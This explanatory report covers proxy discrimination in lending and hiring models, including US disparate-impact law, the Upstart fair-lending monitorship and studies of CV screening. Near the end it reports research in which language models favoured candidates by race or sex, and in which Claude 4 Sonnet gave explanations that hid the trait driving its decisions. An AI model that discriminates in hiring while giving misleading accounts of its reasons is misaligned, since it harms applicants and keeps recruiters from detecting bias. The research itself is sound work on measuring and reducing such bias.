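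US law, however, also requires intent. Under the new Regulation B commentary, even a neutral criterion breaks the law if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic. This clearly covers the company that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine, which uses postal codes to hide that it is deliberately rejecting an ethnic group. It is less clear that it covers a lender whose model came to use school as a predictor without anyone choosing it. The 1979 ruling on the hiring preference for veterans held that knowing a rule will hurt a group is not enough to show intent.

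If a lender finds that school predicts nothing within either group but keeps using it anyway, a court could infer intent to discriminate. Intent-based liability therefore gives lenders a reason not to check their own models. Checking is already difficult because US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending.

British courts care less about motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay and his wife did not. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because pensionable age itself depended on sex. South school has no such built-in connection with ethnicity, and half of the applicants from South school belong to A. A British claimant would therefore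 probably have to claim indirect discrimination, which would succeed only if the lender failed to justify the rule.

### The accuracy defence

Lenders and employers usually defend a disputed input by saying that it works. The argument goes:

1. School predicts repayment.
2. Predicting repayment accurately is a legitimate aim.
3. Therefore the lender is justified in using school.

The second premise is sound, because lenders need to know who is likely to repay, and borrowers also suffer when they take on loans they cannot afford. But the conclusion follows only if serving a legitimate aim is enough to justify a practice, and it is not enough under section 19 or the US test.

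The first premise depends on what the lender means by repayment. The model predicts a label, perhaps whether a borrower missed a payment in the first year, which may be a poor guide to whether the lender gets its money back. Past treatment can also affect the label. If the lender used to charge South graduates higher interest, some of them may have defaulted because of it, and those defaults would raise the predicted risk for later applicants from South.

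The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill defended its hiring tests with a study comparing employees' test scores with how their supervisors ranked them. The Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. A model that accurately predicts managers' ratings has the same weakness if the employer cannot show that the ratings reflect good work.

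Even with a sound label, an input may improve predictions only slightly while excluding most of a minority. Proportionality requires a court to weigh the gain against the harm, so showing that an input improves the model does not settle whether its use is justified. The accuracy argument is weakest for a close proxy. When only group affects repayment, using school does make the lender's predictions slightly better, but so would recording each applicant's ethnicity. A defence based on accuracy alone is therefore too broad, because it would also justify using ethnicity directly.

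The lender may also have a better option. Suppose that only school matters, but South's average repayment rate of 80% combines two equal halves: applicants with steady jobs, who repay at 90%, and the rest, who repay at 70%. The split is the same in both groups. A lender that also accepts South graduates with steady jobs approves 720 of the 800 members of A and 120 of the 200 members of B. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the lender earns an extra 480. Rejecting all South graduates was therefore unnecessary, even though school does predict repayment. Lenders can search for such alternatives systematically.

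Defenders of the lender have a good reply when no such alternative exists. A less accurate model hurts the lender, other borrowers who pay more, or the people who receive loans and default. The lender did not create the differences between the schools. If it stops using school, it may fall back on cruder rules or loan officers' hunches, which could be worse for group B. Nor should a lender lose a case because critics can imagine a better model that nobody has built or tested. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court said that defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies.

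This reply justifies using some proxies. If school predicts actual losses within each group, the gain is substantial, and nobody can find a workable alternative, a lender has a serious defence in all three legal systems. But the lender has to produce evidence of each condition for its particular model and applicants, and an overall accuracy score is not evidence of any of them.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

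In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president can use an executive order to tell agencies what to enforce and which regulations to reconsider, but not to repeal an Act of Congress or stop private citizens from suing under it.

The CFPB then published its new version of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that ECOA does not recognize the effects test. About 64,500 people and organizations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it, but the Bureau adopted it unchanged.

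The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. Title VII, the employment law, prohibits certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional committee reports, but the CFPB argues that these cannot make up for the missing language.

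Consumer groups among the critics, including the National Association of Consumer Advocates in *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), also argue from the text that "on the basis of" covers effects as well as motives. Congress wrote ECOA soon after *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court had used the same words to describe disparate impact. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA also makes the extent to which a violation was "intentional" a factor in punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answers that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to deliberate malice.

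The most difficult precedent for the Bureau concerns section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending. Like ECOA, the section prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau replies that the Court gave little explanation and that section 805 contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed. ECOA has no equivalent. A court could accept this distinction, but it would have to explain why such similar language allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages but not over car loans.

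The Bureau also has policy reasons. It fears that lenders worried about disparities will start considering race to even out their results, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also thinks liability may discourage new lending methods, including AI models that could expand access to credit. The National Association of Consumer Advocates objected that the Bureau could not give a concrete example of the harms it described.

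The worry about race has some precedent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Replacing school with a better predictor before a model goes live looks much more like designing a fair test than like changing individual results afterwards.

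Opponents warned that AI models make disparate-impact claims more important, because intent is hard to prove when a program has found the pattern. The Bureau answered that Congress had chosen this outcome. Several commenters also asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to test their own compliance. It declined, so lenders that want to look for proxies have less guidance than they requested.

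Courts will ultimately decide what ECOA means. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, though the Supreme Court set aside one of those judgments on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the question. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

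On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes. They are challenging the end of the effects test and new limits on two other protections, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second suit against the rule.

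### Claims that remain

The Bureau's rule interprets only ECOA, so the position in the US now depends on what kind of decision a model makes.

| Decision | Federal law | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act | Allowed, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Car, student or personal loan | ECOA | Not recognized by the CFPB; undecided by the Supreme Court |
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII | Allowed since 1971, and written into the statute in 1991 |
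| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Allowed for employees since 2005; courts disagree about job applicants |

A lender that used the school rule for both mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages, but would have a good chance of avoiding one over the car loans. Employers also have an easier defense under the age discrimination law, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

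Legal rights matter less if nobody enforces them. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. That leaves enforcement to the states and to private plaintiffs, who rarely know how a model scored them.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights in lending, employment and other areas, and promised to keep enforcing existing protections, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). Massachusetts had already settled with the student lender Earnest in 2025 over a model that used data about applicants' schools.

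New Jersey has gone further and adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If that argument succeeds, it could threaten similar rules in other states. The argument is weaker against a rule that leads a lender to drop a close proxy for race, because the lender would then be paying less attention to race.

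## School data in lending models and the search for less discriminatory alternatives

Real lenders, like the invented one in the two-school example, have scored applicants by where they studied. Most lenders judge people by how they repaid earlier debts, which does not work for anyone who has never had one. In 2017 the CFPB estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit history and that another 19 million had one too short or too old to produce a score. These people struggle to get the loans that would help them build a history. The law firm Relman Colfax describes this problem in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), and notes that Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than White or Asian Americans to lack a score.

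Upstart, the platform where Sharma works, launched in 2014 to reach such borrowers. Someone with no credit score could qualify by holding or studying for a degree, and the model also factored in which school they attended. By Upstart's figures, its model approved 27% more applicants than one using traditional data, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group the company tested.

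The CFPB published these results but did not replicate them, and Upstart had built the traditional model for the comparison. The results also do not show whether the gaps between groups narrowed. If approvals rise from 50% to 75% in one group and from 40% to 50% in another, both groups gain, but the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

### Educational redlining

Critics object that school data describes an applicant's schoolmates. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared its use in student lending to the redlining of neighbourhoods, and the practice became known as educational redlining. Some lenders were using a school's cohort default rate, the rate at which its students default on student loans.

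In 2012 the CFPB found that using this rate "may have a disparate impact on minority students", because they are concentrated at schools with high rates. They could have less access to credit, or pay more for it, than equally creditworthy White students at other schools. Democratic senators quoted this finding in a 2020 review, *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. The finding describes a risk and does not measure actual losses. In 2014, however, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found that Sallie Mae had violated ECOA by using default rates to price student loans.

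All credit scoring relies on how other people behaved, but school data can lower applicants' scores for their schoolmates' defaults rather than for something they did themselves, such as missing a payment. This affects applicants with short credit histories most, because the less a lender knows about them, the more their scores depend on the school's average. The model will underrate a reliable borrower from a school with a poor average. If that school mainly serves a minority, most of the borrowers underrated this way will belong to that minority.

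### The 2020 comparison of colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, published a test of Upstart's prices. It requested quotes on Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans over five years. It kept the applicant's job, income and savings the same and changed the college.

A graduate of Howard University, where 89% of students are Black, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University (NYU). A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has a high percentage of Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more than the NYU graduate. Katherine Welbeck of the Center saw no explanation for the Howard gap other than the school (KPBS, 2020).

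Upstart replied that the Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months using one person's credit report. Both the report and the model had changed in that time, and Upstart attributed about half of the price differences to those changes. It added that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the 26. The Center answered that any relevant changes in the credit score fell outside the period it had used.

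Even by Upstart's account, about half of the difference remains, or roughly $1,750 for the Howard graduate. So the test is good evidence that a person's college could change the price, but weaker evidence about minority-serving colleges in general, because the Center presented only three of the quotes and Upstart's reply implies that graduates of some other colleges got worse quotes than Howard's.

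### From test scores to graduates' incomes

At the time, Upstart's model sorted more than 2,900 schools into about eight groups by their students' average admission test scores. Upstart told the senators that these groups were a weaker indicator of race than ordinary credit scores. It estimated that 18% of applicants from the lowest-scoring schools were Black, compared with 11% of those from the highest-scoring schools. For FICO, a widely used credit score, the shares were 25% in the lowest band and 8% in the highest.

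The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, pointed out that more than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of Upstart's rankings. Both claims can be true, because a group of several hundred schools can have a fairly ordinary racial mix overall while nearly every graduate of a historically Black college still gets a low-ranked group's value. The comparison with FICO is also a weak test, since credit scores produce large racial disparities.

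Upstart then stopped using test scores and began grouping schools by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial minority. For example, if graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average. The model therefore treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. A college where 70% of students are Hispanic gets no adjustment. Every applicant's score also still depends partly on what other people earn.

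### How the monitor looked for close proxies

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor's later reports appeared in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. The monitor examined the model after Upstart had changed its school data, and did not test the effect of those changes.

The monitor looked for close proxies, which are variables that predict repayment solely or largely through a protected characteristic. It first trained separate models to predict group membership from all of Upstart's inputs. It estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual group members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

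| Characteristic | Random guessing from group shares | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter, although it set no numerical cut-off for them. It also gave each input an "information value", a measure of how well that input alone separates the groups, and would flag any input above 0.3. Every input scored below 0.1 for race and national origin and below 0.3 for sex, so the monitor did no further testing.

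For age, however, several inputs passed 0.3, including the year of an applicant's latest degree. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model with and without the flagged inputs, first on borrowers under 62 only and then on those aged 62 or over only. An input that helps only by revealing a borrower's age group would not improve predictions within one group. Removing the flagged inputs had small effects on performance, but at least one was statistically significant, so the monitor concluded that the inputs were probably not close proxies for age.

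This shows that the inputs are useful for more than separating people aged 62 or older from younger people. It is weaker evidence that this separation isn't their main use, because a small effect could remain even if age explained most of their usefulness. Graduation year also indicates age among people under 62. Upstart already capped such inputs, treating everyone beyond a set limit the same, and it accepted the monitor's advice to cap graduation year more tightly.

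The monitor found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, national origin or sex, but it did not rule them out. Its tests could not detect proxies that form when inputs combine inside the model.

### Disparities for Black applicants

Upstart's model estimates how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early, since early repayment means the lender loses interest. A pricing program converts the estimates into an interest rate, and Upstart declines the applicant if the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. The same difference in estimates can therefore lead to refusals at a lender with a low maximum and to higher interest rates at one with a high maximum.

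The monitor used the adverse impact ratio for approvals and the standardized mean difference for interest rates. The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely rates vary. For example, if the averages are 23% and 20% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the result is 0.3.

A disparity led to a search for alternatives only if it was both statistically and practically significant. Statistical significance meant a p-value of 0.05 or less for interest rates and a gap of more than two standard deviations for approvals. Practical significance meant an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardized mean difference above 0.30. Relman Colfax chose 0.90 over the four-fifths rule's 0.80 partly because a lender can rebuild and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can redesign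 a hiring test.

The practical threshold also stops trivial declines from blocking large improvements. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the 0.01 drop for women could rule out the alternative.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90. Women's was between 0.90 and 1, and Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had favourable ratios. No gap in interest rates reached 0.30. The ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2022, but the monitor did not publish the exact figure. These comparisons do not account for differences in creditworthiness, so they do not establish unlawful discrimination.

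### Keeping, coarsening or removing a school variable

A lender with such a disparity can keep a disputed variable, remove it, or coarsen it by merging its values into broader categories. In an invented example, 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B each attended one of four colleges. The lender knows only which college each applicant attended, and both groups repay at the same rate within each college.

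| College | Group A | Group B | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 380 | 20 | 92% |
| X | 260 | 40 | 90% |
| Y | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| Z | 40 | 60 | 78% |

As in the earlier example, a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 60, so the lender approves applicants whose predicted repayment rate is above about 86%.

| Treatment of college | Colleges approved | Selection rates, A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Profit |
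|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four values | W, X | 80% and 30% | 0.38 | 2,660 |
| Merge X and Y | W, X, Y | 95% and 70% | 0.74 | 2,420 |
| Remove | All | 100% and 100% | 1.00 | 1,880 |

Coarsening nearly doubles the ratio and reduces profit by 9%, while removal closes the gap and reduces profit by 29%. The effect of coarsening depends on which colleges the lender merges. Merging Y and Z instead would change nothing, because their combined repayment rate is 82% and the lender would still refuse both. Coarsening can also hurt graduates of a strong college if the lender merges it with weaker ones.

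Real models have many other inputs, which makes the effects harder to predict. Removing school may achieve little if other inputs carry the same information, and it may hurt applicants with no credit history whose degree would have got them a loan. Sharma's adjuster alters the value for each applicant instead of merging categories, but a flexible model may undo the change.

A lender could also replace data about an applicant's school with data about the applicant. MeasureOne, a data company, told the senators that its credit score uses a student's own grades, credits and type of degree but ignores the college and subject. Such a score doesn't depend on the student's schoolmates, but the lender would still have to test it for disparities.

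### How to search for an alternative

With hundreds of inputs, nobody can work out the best combination by hand. A search for a less discriminatory alternative usually goes as follows:

1. The developer chooses a measure of error and a measure of disparity, and records how the current model performs on both.
2. A program trains many alternatives with different sets of inputs or different training settings.
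3. The developer tests each one on loans left out of its training and plots error against disparity.
4. The developer discards any model that another one beats on both measures.
5. Among the rest, the developer picks the model with the smallest disparity that still meets the business need.

Group data guides the search, but the finished model does not use it to score applicants. The monitor also required that an alternative not create a significant disparity for another group, worsen an existing one, or become meaningfully less accurate for a different protected group.

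Most of the alternatives to Upstart's model were too inaccurate or did not improve approval ratios. The monitor focused on two, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart's error measure is confidential, so the table gives only the change in points.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
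| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, although the monitor found that the model overpredicted defaults. They also leave out refused applicants who would have repaid. Model 2 predicted default as well as the current model did. Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted but wrongly flagged fewer of those who repaid.

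Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. Such updates can be large; in April 2022 Upstart had told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. Relman Colfax did not publish which inputs Model 2 left out, so its work does not show whether school data contributed to the gap for Black applicants.

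### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on whether a model like Model 2 is accurate enough. In an invented example that illustrates why, a lender tests two models on the same five sets of loans, and lower numbers are better.

| Error on each set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
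| Alternative | 474 | 495 | 506 | 515 | 535 | 505 |

The current model's error varies from set to set, so its average is uncertain, with a standard error of 10 points. There is about a 68% chance that a similar test would give an average between 490 and 510. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average of 505 is inside that range. The lender was willing to use the current model knowing that its error might turn out to be 505, so the monitor reasons that the lender can hardly reject another model for the same error.

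Upstart compares the models on each of the five sets. The alternative is worse on all of them, by 4 to 6 points, and such a consistent difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Upstart would therefore reject the alternative. The company argues that it depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate because it compares the two directly. Some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models and cancels out in the comparison. The monitor's range also depends on how many sets of loans are tested. It was 10 points either side with Upstart's five sets and would have been about 5 with fifteen. A lender that tested less would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy, for no business reason.

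But a real difference in accuracy may be too small to matter, and the monitor found some evidence of this. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The alternative did better on two of five subsets of those later loans. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which inputs to drop.

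The monitor also makes a practical argument that developers build the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen error measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warns that a lender that insists on matching the current model's score exactly will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that even elaborate testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

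A lender could avoid much of this dispute by deciding before the search how large a loss of accuracy would matter to the business. Some lenders already do this. If they would tolerate a 5% drop in an accuracy measure before rebuilding a model, they accept the same drop in an alternative. Upstart typically updates its model only for a gain of at least one point. By that standard, Model 2's 4.8-point difference would matter if it persisted in live use, but a 0.4-point difference would not.

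The law does not settle the question. In 2022 the monitor knew of no court decision in a comparable case. The test in the old Regulation B commentary was whether less disparate means could "reasonably" achieve the lender's need "as well", and each side can rely on part of that wording. The CFPB withdrew that test in July 2026, so a court considering a personal loan may first have to decide whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

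By the end of the monitorship, Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and disparity tests before every model update. It had also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities and provides feedback to reduce them during training. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use this method only when the ratio fell below 0.80. It planned to use a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

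## How hiring models pick up group membership from a CV

A CV is mostly free text. Applicants decide what to mention and how to word it, and a model that processes the whole document can use any word or combination of words as an input. This makes possible proxies harder to list and test than those in a loan application, which has a fixed set of fields.

Derek Mobley is a jobseeker suing Workday, a US company whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley's CV includes his graduation in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men. The college suggests he is a Black man, and the year suggests he is now in his early fifties. An employer could delete his name, photograph and date of birth and still work out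 his race, sex and approximate age.

Other details carry similar information, though usually less clearly.

| Detail on the CV | What it may indicate about group membership | What else it tells an employer |
|---|---|---|
| College | Race or sex | Education |
| Clubs | Sex, race or religion | Interests, leadership |
| Gap in employment | Disability, or sex if the applicant was raising children | How recent the experience is |
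| Graduation year | Age | Length of experience |
| Address | Race or ethnicity | Distance from work |
| Phrasing | Sex or ethnicity | Writing ability |

An employer that deleted every clue to group membership from a CV would have little left to assess. Keeping only the weak clues does not solve the problem either, because together they can still reveal group membership, which is known as redundant encoding. An example is a year out of work followed by part-time work and a role in a parents' group.

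Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are well suited to picking up combinations of details that suggest group membership. A model trained only on an employer's past CVs can learn that a college matters only if enough of those CVs mention it. A language model has also learned from a large amount of other text, so it may associate Morehouse College with Black students before it reads any of the employer's CVs. Karvonen and Marks (2025) note in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such models can also infer demographic traits from writing style.

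### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known example of a hiring model that learned to recognize group membership comes from Amazon. In 2014, the company started building programs that gave applicants between one and five stars, five people familiar with the project told Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The programs learned from patterns in CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men (Recruiter, 2018, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*). By 2015, the company had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

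Amazon's automated hiring tool marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in a women's rugby team, and candidates from certain women's colleges. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

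Whether a hiring model penalizes a word like "women's" depends on what it learns to predict. Suppose an employer's records cover 900 men and 100 women, and it hired 10% of each. The word would then not help predict who got hired, so nothing in the records would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalize it. A model that scores CVs by their resemblance to a typical past CV might still penalize the word because it is rare.

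According to a Longterm Wiki summary of the Reuters report, Amazon's engineers could not guarantee that deleting the offending words would stop the model from sorting people in other discriminatory ways. Removing "women's" from "women's rugby captain" still leaves possible clues in the applicant's college, other activities and career breaks.

Besides being biased, the tool was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down, according to the Reuters text in Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

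### The paired CV experiment

Researchers can test whether a detail affects a model's assessment by submitting two versions of a CV that differ only in that detail. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers invented CVs under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. The comparison is better controlled with a model, because the same model can assess both versions without the first affecting its assessment of the second.

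In a hypothetical example, a researcher submits each of 1,000 CVs to a model twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B.

| Model's answers | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Interview under both names | 300 |
| Interview only under the A name | 80 |
| Interview only under the B name | 20 |
| Reject under both names | 600 |

The interview rates are 38% and 32%. The gap of 6 percentage points comes entirely from the 100 CVs with different answers and equals (80 − 20) / 1,000. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, therefore uses only those 100 of the 1,000 CVs. If the name had no systematic effect, the 100 changed answers should split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split of 80 to 20.

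A gap in selection rates matters more when a tool selects few candidates. Rates of 38% and 32% give an adverse impact ratio of 0.84, while rates of 10% and 4%, also 6 points apart, would give a ratio of 0.4.

A gap of zero between the interview rates can also hide changes in both directions. If the 100 changed answers had split 50 to 50, the two versions would have had equal interview rates, even though a tenth of the decisions differed. Running each version several times would show whether the name or randomness in the model's answers caused the changes.

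### Realistic job details and the return of bias

Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on eight language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test material included 111 real CVs from information technology. Names and pronouns signalled whether a candidate was Black or White and male or female, and the model had to say whether to interview them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results show what can go wrong rather than how large the gaps are today.

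Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. These seemed to work in a simple set-up, where the gaps between Black and White candidates were about 2 points or less in the four models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one of the four models, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11, and the gaps in the three commercial models were between 6 and 9 points.

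Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. An employer that tested its tool with one prompt could therefore get a very different result after changing a few sentences in that prompt.

Part of the difference may come from how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95%, which left few borderline cases for a name to affect. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell to 40% in the realistic setting. If its 11-point gap was centred on that rate, it accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of White candidates, an adverse impact ratio of 0.76. But two other models developed gaps while still accepting about 80%, so acceptance rates probably don't explain the whole difference.

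Whenever the realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gaps between women and men were generally smaller. Amazon's tool had marked women down, so an employer cannot infer the direction of bias from a model's ability to detect a group. Title VII protects White and male applicants as well as Black and female ones.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but removing it left gaps of similar size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates in a test that used the culture of Palantir, a data analysis company, and a job in Texas. The instructions against discrimination may have contributed, since the reported averages come from prompts that included them. One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

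Other studies found smaller gaps or different kinds of bias. Karvonen and Marks report that An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found race and gender gaps of only 1% to 2% in a large study that included job descriptions and locations. They also cite a 2024 benchmark that found bias against men and a 2025 study that found bias against candidates with disabilities. These results do not support a single figure for how biased language models are in hiring.

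### College as a clue to race

An employer might try to prevent such gaps by removing names and pronouns from CVs. To test whether this works, Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Howard was paired with Georgetown, in Washington, and Morehouse with Emory, in Atlanta. The colleges in each pair had broadly comparable academic standing.

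When the prompt included Meta's details, the open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Across this test and a separate test of names for a selective job at General Motors, the largest gap was 7.6 points. The CVs were otherwise identical.

The models could have been responding to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. To check, Karvonen and Marks averaged the numbers a model computes internally as it reads texts about Black candidates, did the same for White candidates, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" associated with race. The texts came from a separate set of artificial examples that did not use the colleges as clues to race.

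They then moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the model's internal state, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint. The formula leaves everything else in v unchanged.

This edit greatly reduced the college gap. Across all the tests, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. If the models had been responding only to prestige, removing a direction learned from names should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the college line and the names affected the models through a shared internal representation of race, although the removed direction may also contain some information about other traits.

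The edit slightly reduced general ability, lowering scores on a standard knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers usually don't have when they rent a commercial model.

Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, but none of its explanations mentioned either. In one pair, it treated a long military and government career as transferable experience when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but counted it against the candidate when the same CV had the name Todd Baker. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to suspect bias.

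### Limits of paired tests for tools in use

A paired test isolates the effect of one detail but does not measure a hiring tool's overall effect on a group. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts everyone else, and that 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a gap. Changing the name on a CV would never change the result, so a test using names would find no bias. Yet the tool would accept 70% of women and 90% of men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.78.

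The researcher could test the effect of the career gap by adding it to otherwise identical CVs. This would show whether the gap changes the tool's output, but not whether it should. An employer may regard recent experience as a qualification, while an applicant who was ill may regard the gap as a proxy for disability. The researcher cannot use the experiment to decide which details count as qualifications and should therefore be the same on every CV.

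The tests by Karvonen and Marks also left out much of a real hiring process. They typically lacked detailed job descriptions, covered only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and did not test age or disability. A commercial tool may use a different model, and an employer may rank applicants instead of asking for a yes or no. Recruiters may then follow the ranking closely or ignore it. Paired tests can show that a tool is capable of discriminating, but measuring its actual effect requires records of who applied and what happened to them.

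### Mobley v. Workday

Such records are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about whether a software company is liable for bias in the tools it sells to employers. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. So far, courts have ruled on which claims may continue and who may join them.

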